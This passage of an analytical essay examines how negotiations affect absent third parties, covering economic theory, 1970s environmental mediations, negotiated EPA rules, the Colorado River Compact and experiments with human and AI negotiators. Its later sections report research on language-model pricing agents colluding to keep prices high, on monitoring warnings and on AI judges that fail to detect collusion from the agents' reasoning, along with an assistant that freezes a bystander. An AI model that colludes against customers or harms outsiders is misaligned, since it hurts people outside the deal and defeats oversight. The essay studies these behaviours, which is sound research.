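Everyone whose interests this model counts receives an offer. Segal mentions people who do not, such as consumers who pay more after a merger, only in a footnote, where he notes that his idea of efficiency then has no moral force. His results therefore count against the idea that including absent people is enough to protect them. The firm dealt with each of the farmers, but separately. An AI mediator that consulted the villagers one household at a time could leave them in much the same position.

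### Paying to stop a sale

Segal also considers a principal who can make each person's deal depend on everyone's answers. The principal can then reach the best total outcome and still do well by threatening anyone who refuses with the worst result available. The quarry firm could charge each farmer 30 not to dig, and threaten to put a pit next door to whoever refuses. The land stays in use, the total stays at 100, and the firm collects 60 without digging.

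Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, study this kind of threat in an auction. A seller has one item, and each buyer who does not get it suffers a harm that depends on who does. They find that the seller can collect money even from buyers who get nothing. If the harms are much larger than the item's value to any buyer, the seller does best by charging the buyers to keep the item unsold.

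Suppose two hostile countries each value a weapon at 10 and would each lose 50 if the other had it. The seller could charge one of them 60, 10 for the weapon and 50 for keeping it from the enemy. But it could earn 100 by charging each country 50 for a promise to sell to neither. Nobody gets the weapon, which is the best result for the group. Yet each country is 50 worse off than if the seller had never appeared, the same loss it would suffer if its enemy bought the weapon.

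The model gives the seller a great deal of power. Kodritsch (2011) points out in *Mechanism Design in the Presence of Externalities* that the seller can commit to the rules in advance, that buyers suffer the harm whether or not they take part, and that nobody can bargain the harm away later. According to an earlier version of the paper, groups of buyers cannot upset the result if they cannot make side payments to one another. Two countries that could make a binding agreement never to buy would not need to pay the seller.

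Now suppose only one of the two countries is in the talks. The seller has no one else to sell to, so it sells to that country for up to 10, and the absent country loses 50. If the absent country had joined the talks, it would have prevented the sale but paid 50 to do so. An outsider with no rights may therefore change the outcome by taking part and still be no better off.

The threat of harm can also slow negotiations. *Negative Externalities May Cause Delay in Negotiation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1995) models a seller negotiating with several buyers over many rounds before a deadline. In some cases, a sale can happen only in certain rounds. In others, one particular buyer is almost certain to get the item, even though chance plays a part. A threatened buyer may have reason to wait, since someone else might pay to keep the item from a buyer who would cause harm. A companion article, *Cyclical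 Delay in Bargaining with Externalities*, shows that long delays can occur even without a deadline when the externalities are negative. Participants in that model have complete information, so the delay does not come from anyone keeping secrets.

In *Multilateral contracting with externalities*, Gomes models deals that people can write and renegotiate over time, and finds no delay when a contract among all of them is efficient. For an AI mediator, this is a reason to draft one agreement for the firm, the council and the village together rather than a chain of private ones.

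### What cheaper bargaining would change

AI agents could weaken one of the main objections to Coase's argument, that real bargaining is expensive. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check compliance at very low cost. An agent can hold many negotiations at once and continue them for months. The chapter is mostly about markets, not harm to outsiders, and its title refers to Coase's earlier work (1937) on why firms exist. But the same costs also affect whether a village can bargain over its water.

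Suppose the village has 400 households, each of which would lose 0.2 under plan X. Moving to plan Y would save the households 70 in total and leave the parties 20 worse off, for a net gain of 50. If following the talks takes 0.15 worth of time and advice per household, the total is 60, and bargaining isn't worth it. If an AI agent reduces that to 0.01 per household, the total is 4, and everyone could gain.

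The households would still have to raise the money, and each would prefer to let the others pay. They could all pledge to pay only if everybody else does, so that any refusal would end the deal. Segal shows why such schemes tend to fail in large groups, even if each reply has only a small chance of getting lost. If each household has a 1% chance of failing to reply, all 400 will reply only about 2% of the time. If the scheme tolerates missing replies, households are again tempted to hold out. Reliable agents could make a real difference, because with a failure rate of 0.01%, all 400 would reply about 96% of the time.

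Agents could also help people join forces against a stronger party. The three buyers in Georgiadis's example could agree to refuse exclusive contracts, and the two farmers could agree not to sell. In both cases, the person making the offers profits because the others can't coordinate.

But lower negotiating costs help the parties too. Suppose two firms could gain 3 from a deal that would leave outsiders 5 worse off. The firms won't bother if the deal costs 4 to negotiate, but they will sign if agents bring that cost down to 1. The outsiders could stop the deal by paying the firms a little over 2, but only if they hear about it in time. To do that, they would have to watch every deal that might affect them, while the firms only have to keep track of their own.

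Shahidi and colleagues recognise that agents can leave everyone worse off even when each person has good reason to use one. If applying for a job takes no effort, employers receive floods of applications and struggle to find the right candidate. Visits from AI agents cost websites money, and the internet company Cloudflare now lets them charge for each visit. Charging works there because the website can see who is visiting and refuse entry. But the village may not know that the firm and the council are talking, and it can't keep the pollution out.

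Some features that make agents attractive to their principals would make this worse. Shahidi and colleagues mention that Disney bought land for its Florida resort anonymously so that owners would not raise their prices, and suggest that agents could offer similar privacy. They add that market designers must balance anonymity against the need to verify who is dealing. Privacy stops sellers from exploiting what they know about a buyer, but it also hides the buyer's plans from the neighbours. Reducing the time and money needed to negotiate would also make it easier to approach people one at a time, which is how the seller in Georgiadis's example signs up its customers without paying them.

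Reducing the time and money that bargaining takes is therefore most likely to bring in outsiders who already exist, know about the deal, have agents of their own, and hold either a right the parties must respect or enough money to pay for a change. A neighbouring school district might meet all these conditions. The rival in Aghion and Bolton's model does not, because when the buyer and seller sign, nobody knows who the rival will be. People who will live downstream in fifty years don't meet them either. They can't send an agent, and the same reduction makes it easier for the parties to write contracts that harm them.

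## What happened to environmental agreements that left groups out

Susskind's practical reason for protecting outsiders is that they may obstruct a deal later. The strength of this reason depends on how often they have done so. His 1981 article describes three American mediations from the 1970s that allow a rough check. In each, a mediator broke a deadlock between opponents, and the participants were satisfied with the result. Regulations that US federal agencies drafted by negotiation provide a larger sample, and the Colorado River, which seven states divided in 1922, provides a record of about a century.

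### Snoqualmie: a dam in exchange for open land

In 1959 the Snoqualmie River, east of Seattle, flooded farms and destroyed many homes and businesses in North Bend. The county asked the Army Corps of Engineers to build a dam on the river's Middle Fork. Environmentalists fought the plan for years, partly because they expected flood protection to bring housing into a wild valley. Governor Dan Evans vetoed the dam twice but agreed that the valley needed some flood protection, and in 1974 he invited two mediators from the University of Washington to help. Zeinemann's *The Characterization of Public Sector Mediation* describes this as perhaps the first mediation of an environmental dispute.

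The mediators chose the ten participants themselves. They searched public records for people who had spoken for each side, and asked around for others with enough standing to win support for a settlement. None of the ten formally represented an organisation, but each was there to speak for people with similar views.

The breakthrough came when the environmentalists realised that the farmers wanted to keep their land, not sell it to developers. The farmers could therefore accept limits on building in return for flood protection, and those limits removed the environmentalists' main objection to a dam. In December 1974 the group agreed on a dam on the North Fork instead of the Middle Fork. Much of the middle valley would stay undeveloped so that floodwater could spread there, and the plan called for buying development rights. Lots in the North Fork valley would have to be at least ten acres.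 The whole agreement would be void if anyone dropped any part of it.

Susskind doubted that the group gave enough thought to other residents of the Seattle region. By limiting building, the group gave up some jobs and tax revenue, and he expected the limits to push development into other places, whose residents had no say. The deal included side payments that owners of neighbouring land considered adequate, but only people close to the works received them.

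Evans, environmental coalitions, the farmers' organisation and county officials all backed the plan, but it failed because it still needed the governor's cooperation and voters elected a new governor. The wider region's absence seems to have had little to do with the failure.

### Brayton Point: from oil to coal

After the oil embargo of 1973–74, Congress let the federal government order power stations to burn coal instead of oil. The Department of Energy chose Brayton Point in Somerset, Massachusetts, the largest fossil-fuel power station in New England, and planned to ban oil in three of its four units. The New England Power Company, which ran the station, was ready to fight the order in court. It especially wanted to avoid installing scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke and would have cost $153.8 million by the company's estimate.

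David O'Connor, a mediator from a nonprofit energy centre, worked with the company, the Department of Energy, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the state regulator for eleven months before they reached a deal. The company would install equipment to catch more soot and ash, and switch one unit to coal each year from 1981 to 1983. In return, the state would fix the plant's pollution limits for at least ten years. An EPA study made this easier by finding that wind-blown dust, not power stations, caused most of the local violations of the standard for airborne particles.

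The public took no direct part in the negotiations. The negotiators limited the final talks to those most directly concerned, which made the agreement easier to draft, and relied on public hearings to win everyone else's approval. The hearings let local people object, and the EPA had approved the plan by July 1979. But by then the negotiators had settled the main question without seriously considering whether the plant should keep burning oil.

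The possible victims also lived much further away. Susskind thought the agreement might worsen acid rain throughout the Northeast. Someone who fished a lake in another state would have had little reason to attend a hearing about a power station in Somerset, and could hardly have shown how much of the lake's acid came from the station.

### Foothills: environmental groups brought in late

The Denver Water Board wanted to build a treatment plant, a dam and a reservoir on the South Platte River. Environmentalists argued that the city would not need the extra capacity if people used less water, especially on their lawns. They also feared that the project would encourage suburban sprawl and damage Waterton Canyon, a valuable area for wildlife and recreation. Part of the site was federal land, so the Board needed federal permits, which gave its opponents a way to delay the work.

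The Board refused mediation until Tim Wirth, a congressman who had already backed the project, offered to mediate. Wirth settled the basic terms with only the Board, the EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers. Their final session started at ten in the evening, and Wirth insisted that it continue until they agreed. He then brought in the environmental groups, wrongly assuming that one prominent activist, John Birmingham, could speak for all of them. The others demanded changes but got only minor ones.

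Under the settlement, the Board could build the dam where it wanted. In return, it guaranteed a minimum flow that would leave more water in the river than before, accepted a stricter conservation programme and set up a citizens' advisory committee. It also paid the environmentalists' legal fees from years of lawsuits. The judge in those lawsuits refused to sign the settlement, citing "serious doubts" about whether paying the fees was legal or ethical, but the parties carried it out anyway.

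Environmental splinter groups later challenged the agreement because they felt inadequately represented in the talks. It still held after a year, partly because anyone who broke it risked bad publicity. Wirth promised to denounce the Board publicly if it took water from the guaranteed flow during a drought.

Susskind was also concerned about people who had not objected. Denver residents might face severe water shortages and higher house prices, yet water customers had no chance to choose a negotiator. This complaint is weaker than the others because the Water Board, a public body that supplied those customers, could claim to represent them. Magavern (1988), in *Environmental Mediation: How Valid an Alternative?*, questions even the participants' consent, doubting that a settlement is voluntary when a mediator can use political power to push people into it.

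### What these cases leave unrecorded

By 1981, absent groups had not undone any of the three agreements. The splinter groups at Foothills came closest, and they already belonged to an organised movement with experience in court. But three cases cannot show how often outsiders succeed. Susskind chose them from more than a dozen well-documented cases, while Magavern counts over 160 environmental disputes mediated by mid-1984. Successful mediations are probably overrepresented among the documented cases, because several of the accounts came from the mediators themselves.

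*Environmental Mediation: The Promise and the Challenge* (Harder, 1995) reports that the most comprehensive analysis at the time had found a 78% rate of agreement among parties who tried mediation or a similar method. That figure does not measure how anyone other than those parties fared.

Most of the harms in Susskind's article are also predictions. He published it in the year the first unit at Brayton Point was due to start burning coal, so nobody could yet have measured the effect on distant lakes. Somebody would have had to return years later to estimate what the lakes would have been like without the deal, and neither the parties nor the mediator had much reason to pay for that work. Twenty years after Susskind's article, Zeinemann still found little in the mediation literature about such spillovers.

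Harder points out that parties who settle privately do not have to give public notice. An agreement may therefore go unchallenged either because it harmed no one or because the people it harmed never heard of it. Federal regulations are easier to study because agencies must publish them and courts keep records of who sues.

### Regulations written by consensus, and who sued

An American agency usually drafts a regulation and then asks the public for comments. In negotiated rulemaking, it first brings together companies, citizen groups and its own staff to agree on a draft. Supporters expected this to prevent lawsuits, because likely opponents would have helped write the rule. Congress endorsed the method in 1990.

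*Reg Neg Redux* (Schuck and Kochevar, 2014) explains that the law requires the agency to publish a list of the interests it expects the rule to affect and the people it proposes to represent them. Anyone who would be significantly affected and lacks adequate representation can apply for a seat. The agency must still invite comments on the draft, and courts can still review the final rule. A village like the one in the quarry example would be much better protected under this system than in private talks, if someone there saw the notice and could afford to take part. The paper cites a study in which participants in these negotiations used nearly twice as large a share of their resources as participants in ordinary rulemaking.

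To find out whether negotiation had reduced lawsuits, Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, searched court records for challenges to EPA rules.

| EPA rules | Share that someone challenged in court |
|---|---|
| All 12 completed negotiated rules | 50% |
| All rules, 1987–1991 | 26% |
| Significant rules under two major pollution laws, 1980–1991 | 35% |
| Major rules under the same two laws, 1983–1991 | 57% |

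Coglianese found no analysis behind the claim, long repeated by officials and scholars, that 80% of EPA rules ended up in court. That figure had made negotiation look like a great improvement. He considers a litigation rate of 35% the fairest comparison, because the EPA negotiates significant rules but not especially many of the "major" ones, most of which cost the economy over $100 million a year. On that basis, negotiated rules attracted more lawsuits than similar rules.

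By contrast, Philip Harter, a lawyer who had done much to develop the procedure, told Congress in 1996 that nobody had ever gone to court over a negotiated rule that the agency had issued intact. He published a full reply to Coglianese in 2000. Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, answered that Harter's criticisms lacked support.

The two counts differ mainly because Coglianese and Harter define a challenge differently. Coglianese includes every rule that someone asked a court to review, even if the challenger later settled or withdrew. Harter excludes any rule that the agency changed after the committee had agreed on it. For example, a water suppliers' association sat on the committee for a rule about testing drinking water, then sued because the final rule contained a testing procedure that had not been in the proposal. It withdrew the suit after several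 months of talks with the EPA. Coglianese counts this as a lawsuit that negotiation failed to prevent, while Harter's definition excludes it because the agency had changed the text.

Harter's definition is a fair test of whether people honour a bargain they have made, but an agency that wants to stay out of court needs to know about every lawsuit. Coglianese also argues that even Harter's narrower claim is wrong, because outsiders had sued over rules that the participants accepted.

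Another possible explanation for the high rate, which Schuck and Kochevar raise, is that the EPA picked rules for negotiation that people were likely to fight over anyway. Coglianese thinks the EPA probably picked rules that were less likely to be fought over, since it rejected or abandoned negotiation for two other rules and opponents took both to court.

Twelve rules is also a very small sample. If negotiated rules had the same 35% risk as other significant rules, chance alone would produce six or more challenges about one time in five. The figures are therefore weak evidence that negotiation causes lawsuits. They are stronger evidence against a federal review's claim that negotiation had cut the EPA's rate to 20%, because at that rate six or more challenges would occur only about 2% of the time. Few other studies can settle the question, since *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy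 Benefit* describes most of the evidence as case studies that make no comparison with ordinary rulemaking.

The total also mixes lawsuits by participants with lawsuits by outsiders. Participants or the interests they represented challenged five of the six rules. Outsiders challenged at least two:

- A rule on cleaner petrol made tanker companies liable if the fuel they carried did not meet the new standards. Their trade association, which had about 200 members and no representative on the committee, sued, and the EPA agreed to revise the rule.
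- A rule on wood furniture coatings listed certain chemicals as "of potential concern". Three chemical industry associations that had no part in the talks sued, and the EPA began settlement discussions with them.

In a negotiation over air pollution at the Grand Canyon, environmental groups and the owners of a power station agreed on a plan that politicians and newspapers praised. Five irrigation districts that bought electricity from the station then sued because they expected to pay more for it, but they lost.

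All these outsiders had an organisation, a lawyer and a clear financial loss. The petrol rule affected other people too. Drivers complained of headaches and dizziness from MTBE, an additive that refiners used to meet the standards, and the chemical later turned up in groundwater. A count of lawsuits would miss this harm, though negotiation may not be to blame for it, since a rule written without negotiation might have had the same effects.

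### The Colorado River Compact

In November 1922 seven western states signed the Colorado River Compact, with Herbert Hoover representing the federal government. It divided the states into an upper and a lower group and promised each group 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year. An acre-foot is enough to cover an acre of land one foot deep. The negotiators relied on records from unusually wet years. Since 2000 the river's natural flow has averaged about 12 to 13 million acre-feet a year, less than the 15 million the compact promised. Neither Mexico, where the river reaches the sea, nor any of the tribes who lived along it took part in the talks.

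Both appear briefly in the text. One article preserves the federal government's obligations to the tribes. Another provides that if the United States recognised a Mexican claim, the states would meet it from surplus water first and then share any shortfall equally.

The Compact therefore left the tribes' legal rights intact. The Supreme Court had already held in 1908 that a reservation comes with a right to water, and the tribes' rights are older than those of most farms and cities in the region. But the tribes needed canals and pipes to use the water, and for decades the government mostly built these for other people. The tribes also had to establish how much water they were entitled to through separate lawsuits and settlements. In 1963, more than forty years after the Compact, the Supreme Court recognised rights to about 900,000 acre-feet for five reservations on the lower river.

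The basin's 30 tribes now hold rights to roughly a quarter of the river's flow, and some claims are still unsettled. Other users take much of the water that the tribes cannot yet use, usually without paying them. Around a third of homes on the Navajo reservation have no running water. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that an 1868 treaty does not require the government to take active steps to secure water for the Navajo. It is hard to say how much of this the Compact caused, since the government might have neglected the tribes' canals even if the tribes had signed it.

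Mexico could negotiate as a sovereign country, and a 1944 treaty guaranteed it 1.5 million acre-feet of Colorado River water a year. But the treaty set no clear standard for the water's quality. In 1961 salty drainage from Arizona farms began to damage crops in Mexico's Mexicali Valley, and the two governments did not agree on a lasting salinity limit until 1973. Meanwhile, dams and diversions dried out most of the wetlands in the river's delta, where the Cucapá people had fished for generations.

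Later agreements gave more consideration to some of the absent parties. Under a 2012 deal, the two countries released about 105,000 acre-feet into the dry delta in the spring of 2014, and the river briefly reached the sea. A 2017 agreement committed 210,000 acre-feet to the delta over nine years, with environmental groups providing a third of it. These groups acted as a proxy for the river, but they also contributed water and money to the deal.

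Tribes gained influence in a similar way. By 2019 Arizona needed water from the Gila River Indian Community and the Colorado River Indian Tribes for its drought plan to work, so it had to bargain with them. In 2024 the commission for the upper states agreed to meet regularly with six tribes but did not give them a vote.

The current rules for sharing shortages, which date from 2007, expire at the end of 2026. The seven states missed federal deadlines in November 2025 and February 2026 for agreeing on a replacement, and the federal government published its own draft options in January 2026. Tribal leaders have asked for a formal place in the negotiations. The agreement that supplies water to the delta also expires at the end of 2026.

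## How human and AI negotiators treat outsiders in experiments

An experimenter can run the same negotiation many times and change one thing. The 1922 Colorado River talks happened only once, so nobody can know what the seven states would have agreed to if the tribes had held a vote. Economists have run such experiments with people for decades. Experiments with AI agents are newer, and most involve sellers setting prices, with customers as the absent party.

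### People dividing money beside a passive third player

In 1998 Werner Güth and Eric van Damme published a three-person version of the ultimatum game. In the usual game, one person proposes how to split some money and another accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the split, nobody gets anything. Güth and van Damme added a third player who made no decisions and received whatever the accepted split provided.

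Proposers usually offered the responder a substantial share and left the passive player with around a tenth of the money or less. Güth and van Damme could not clearly attribute a single rejection to the passive player's low share. In a version where the responder saw only what the passive player would get, proposers offered the responder less, which suggests that they had been generous mainly to avoid a rejection.

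The lack of rejections is weaker evidence that responders didn't care about the passive player than it seems. A rejection would have left that player with nothing, so a responder who did care had good reason to accept even a mean split. Proposers didn't have this reason for leaving the passive player with little, since they could have given more out of their own share without risking a rejection. The game is also milder than the quarry deal in one respect, because the passive player got a small part of a windfall, whereas plan X would take away clean water that the village already has.

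### The price of a mouse

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Germany money to let a healthy young mouse die. The mice were surplus animals that the laboratory would have killed without the experiment, so anyone who turned down the money saved a mouse's life. About 46% of the people who decided alone took €10 and let the mouse die.

Other participants bargained in pairs over €20. The seller had a mouse and the buyer had the money. If they agreed on a price, they divided the €20 and the mouse died. About 72% of sellers were willing to trade for €10 or less. Either person could have saved the mouse by refusing, just as either the firm or the council could refuse plan X. To explain this, Falk and Szech suggested that bargainers can share the guilt, see other people trading and become absorbed in the haggling.

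But the pairs bargained over several rounds, while those who decided alone chose only once. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir separated the effect of bargaining from that of repetition by also having individuals choose repeatedly. The market again led to more harm than a single individual choice, but repeated individual choices led to about as much harm as the market. They attribute the gap to repetition. The 72% still describes what people did in that market, but it is no longer good evidence that bargaining itself made them care less.

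Some people do consider outsiders when they trade. Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao (2015) set up a market in which the cheaper product harmed a third party. Many Swiss buyers and sellers kept choosing the harmless product although it cost more to make. Harmful products were more common in the same market in China, although Chinese and Swiss participants showed similar concern for others when making decisions outside the market. How people treat an outsider therefore seems to depend partly on the setting, so designers may be able to influence how an AI negotiator treats outsiders by changing the setting it works in.

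### AI sellers and their customers

If competing sellers keep prices high together, their customers pay more because of an arrangement they had no part in. Customers are slightly better placed than the village because they can buy less. Most of the experiments represent them only as a formula that turns prices into sales.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight AI agents. Each agent acted for a seller, paid the same wholesale price and aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Human competitors who made such an agreement would break price-fixing law.

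When Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents, they still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed prices. Anthropic links this to a general tendency for similar agents to act alike. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for a branch of their code. If sellers tend to make the same choice, each may keep its price up without a promise from the others.

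Anthropic does not name the models that played the pricing game, give their full instructions, or report the price levels or the number of runs. Its account is good evidence that such agents can collude, but without these details it does not show how often they do or how much their customers lose.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. In each round, an agent saw both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The agents could not send messages, and their instructions did not mention cooperation or that the competitor was a machine.

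Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Both told the agents to maximise long-run profit. The first added that they should do nothing to undermine profitability, and the second added that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Under both, prices ended up above the competitive level, at which neither firm could gain by changing its price alone. Prices were much higher under the first set, and profits were close to what a single owner of both firms would earn. In an August 2026 revision of the paper, they report that the findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

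Their demand formula gives an estimate of what customers lose. With a production cost of $1 per unit, the competitive price is about $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.93. Economists measure customers' gain as the most they would have paid minus what they actually paid. If both firms charge the same price p, that gain is 25 × ln(1 + 2e^(4(2 − p))) dollars a round. It falls from about $71.50 at the competitive price to about $32.70 at the monopoly price.

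| | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined profit of the two sellers | $44.60 | $67.50 | +$22.90 |
| Customers' gain | $71.50 | $32.70 | −$38.80 |
| Total | $116.10 | $100.20 | −$15.90 |

Full collusion is worse than plan X by this measure, because the sellers in this market gain less than their customers lose. Plan X left the firm, the council and the village with a positive total of 20.

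To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars. This raised the agent's price by about 5% of the markup a monopolist would add to its costs. Notes favouring undercutting the competitor lowered it by a similar amount. Avoiding price wars therefore seems to be one reason the agents kept prices high, although the researchers could not say what in GPT-4's training had produced this behaviour.

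High prices alone do not prove that the sellers are enforcing a cartel. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that in a real cartel, a firm that cuts its price must expect the others to cut theirs enough to make the move unprofitable. Agents may instead charge too much because they misread the market. Customers pay the same either way, but a regulator would need a different remedy in each case.

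### When collusion breaks down

Differences between sellers in real markets may make it harder for AI sellers to collude against customers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two sellers instructed to maximise long-term profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. The excess fell to 10% when one of them pursued only short-term profit, and to 7% when one had less information about past prices.

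The number of sellers also mattered, though its effect was uneven. Three sellers charged 36% above the competitive price, four charged 11% and five charged 3%. Anthropic reports collusion in games with up to eight agents but gives no prices, so it is unclear whether its results conflict with these.

Competition from a different type of software also kept prices down. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a simpler program that learns prices by trial and error, the excess was 2% if the program had stopped learning and 8% if it was still learning. Pairing two different language models helped customers much less. When a smaller model followed a larger one, prices were still 21% too high. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports on a market with four sellers, each using a low-cost model from a different developer (Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek). Mixing developers did not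 in itself reduce collusion, and a single seller could determine how high prices went. A regulator who only required competing firms to buy their language models from different companies might therefore achieve very little.

### What happens when the instructions change

An obvious remedy is to tell the agents not to collude. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports how a small DeepSeek reasoning model responded to several instructions in the same kind of two-seller market. Each figure in the table is an average from 20 runs of 300 rounds. For comparison, each seller would earn $22.30 a round at the competitive price of $1.47.

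| Instruction to both sellers | Average price | Profit per seller per round |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.67 | $27.36 |
| Maximise profit and collude | $1.78 | $29.47 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | $24.44 |
| The same, with a description of how cartels work | $2.07 | $22.44 |
| Minimise the average market price | $1.32 | $15.01 |

Customers paid more when the sellers were told to avoid collusion than when they were told to collude, and the sellers' profits also fell. The paper's explanation is that the additional text made this small model worse at choosing sensible prices. The average of $1.90 is also imprecise, with a margin of error of plus or minus 18 cents.

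More capable models seem to follow such instructions better. The same paper reports that the instructions were more effective on GPT-5.4, and Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini also responded to a request to avoid collusion. Instructions can therefore work, but the small model's result is a reason to test them before relying on them.

The instruction in the last row of the table is closer to asking agents to consider outsiders, since customers want low prices. It worked, but the agents were no longer trying to earn money for the firms they represented. None of the instructions in the table asked an agent to make a profit while giving some weight to customers' losses. Someone who wanted every affected interest to count would ask roughly that of the quarry firm's negotiator.

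Warnings about being watched had a modest effect. The small DeepSeek model lowered its average price from $1.67 to $1.62 when it was told that its behaviour would be monitored, and to $1.57 when it was told that its thoughts would be monitored too. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested the larger DeepSeek-V3.1 with a similar warning and two stronger measures. Garra measured collusion on a scale from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price.

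The agents scored 0.57 with the wording from Fish and colleagues that had produced the highest prices. The warning reduced this to 0.24, though six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. Reducing the sellers' profits by a penalty that grew with the size and duration of the overcharge lowered the score to 0.08. The agents did not know the penalty formula and saw only that high prices had become less profitable. Adding a third seller that set prices at random around the old competitive level had the largest effect, pushing prices below the new competitive level.

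Garra used one model and only seven runs for each condition, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But the ranking makes sense, because a penalty changes which price is best for the seller, just as a large enough fine would make plan Y more attractive than plan X to the quarry firm. A warning leaves the high price as profitable as before.

Checking the agents' written reasoning may not reveal the problem. In the study that used the DeepSeek instructions, researchers also altered the small model's internal activity directly, which moved its average price between $1.49 and $1.77. A second AI model then read the reasoning and estimated the probability that the agent was colluding. Its estimates stayed between 32% and 34%, and six other AI judges did no better. If this holds for other models, anyone who wants to protect customers will have to measure prices rather than rely on the agents'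 reasoning.

### An assistant that gets in a bystander's way

The sellers in these markets profit directly from their customers' losses. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies an AI assistant that may harm an outsider even though it gains nothing by doing so. In the simulation, a user and a bystander each try to reach goals on a grid of 25 squares, with walls and movable boxes in the way. The assistant learns to help the user, and its training gives no weight to the bystander.

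Yang and colleagues measure "empowerment", meaning how much a person's own actions affect what happens next. Formally, it is the mutual information between the person's next three actions and the state that follows them. In a simpler example with only one action, someone who is equally likely to choose any of four moves, each leading to a different square, has two bits of empowerment. Empowerment falls to 1.5 bits if boxes block two of those moves, so that both leave the person standing still, and to zero if the person cannot move at all.

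The researchers generated 100 random layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. They trained each assistant either to increase the user's empowerment or to work out the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to help with the user's goal |
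|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The last row has the widest gap. Yang and colleagues think the goal-directed assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with its predictions about the user. The assistant that aimed to increase the user's empowerment already allowed for a bystander moving at random, so it had less reason to stop one. Both assistants had the same powers and faced the same layouts, so the difference came from what they had learned to aim for.

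The bystander sometimes lost influence because the assistant failed to help it. In one layout, the bystander began in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not have helped the user. This counted as a loss because the baseline was an assistant acting at random, which would sometimes have moved the box by accident. The quarry example instead compares each plan with no deal. Some of the percentages might be lower if the baseline were having no assistant.

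In a further set of 110 layouts, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The ordinary assistant had reduced the bystander's influence in 106 of these layouts. The new assistant increased it in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally and acknowledge that the simulation does not determine the right weights.

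The people in this study were simple programs that followed planned routes and did not react to the assistant. The study involved no language model and no bargaining. It is best read as a demonstration that an assistant's loyalty to one person can harm another even without a conflict over money, and that giving weight to the second person's interests can reduce that harm but leave the first person worse off.

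### A common negotiation test with no outsiders

Tests of how well language models bargain in groups often build on a 2024 game from *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues adapted the game from a role-playing exercise for teaching negotiation. Six parties discuss a project such as a new airport. One party proposes the project and another provides public money. The others include parties who would benefit, environmentalists who want restrictions, and people whose living conditions the project may harm.

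The parties must settle several issues at once, which gives 720 possible deals. Each party has a secret score sheet that rates any deal up to 100 points, and a minimum score it needs to accept. A deal passes if at least five of the six parties, including the proposer and the funder, get their minimum. The researchers also report the average score of all six.

The scores count only the parties in the talks. The game includes groups that real negotiations often leave out, but a deal can still pass when it leaves one of them worse off. With the best set of instructions, GPT-4 agents reached a passing deal in 81% of games, but all six parties got their minimum in only 33%. In nearly half of the games, therefore, the test recorded a success even though one party, possibly the environmentalists or the people living nearby, would have been better off without the deal.

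In one variant, Abdelnabi and colleagues study manipulation by instructing an agent to wreck the talks. The agent is told to isolate another party by pushing for deals which that party will oppose but others might support. The variant also shows how a party with a seat but no veto can be almost as exposed as an absent one.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) adapts the game to study whether agents learn whom to trust over a series of negotiations. Its version has five parties, and a deal needs four votes. As in the original, only the parties have score sheets.

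Researchers could easily adapt this negotiation to test how agents treat outsiders. They could remove the environmentalists, let the other parties negotiate, and use the environmentalists' score sheet to calculate what the final deal would have been worth to them. In a second set of runs, researchers could tell the agents about the environmentalists' interests.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

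No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured the cost to a passive third party when language models bargain with each other. The pricing games come closest, but their sellers set prices and seldom negotiate terms, and most of the papers report sellers' profits rather than customers' losses. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) has language models divide money with a recipient who cannot refuse. This tests generosity towards someone powerless, but one model decides alone, with no second party to satisfy. There is equally little evidence on the effect of instructions to consider outsiders, because the instructions tested so far concern collusion, monitoring or prices.

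The quarry deal would be enough for a first experiment. Two AI agents could negotiate for the firm and the council under one of three conditions. In the first, they would know only their own principals' gains. In the second, they would also know the village's losses. In the third, they would also be told to take those losses into account. Comparing the first two conditions would show whether agents overlook the village only because they lack information, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the instruction.

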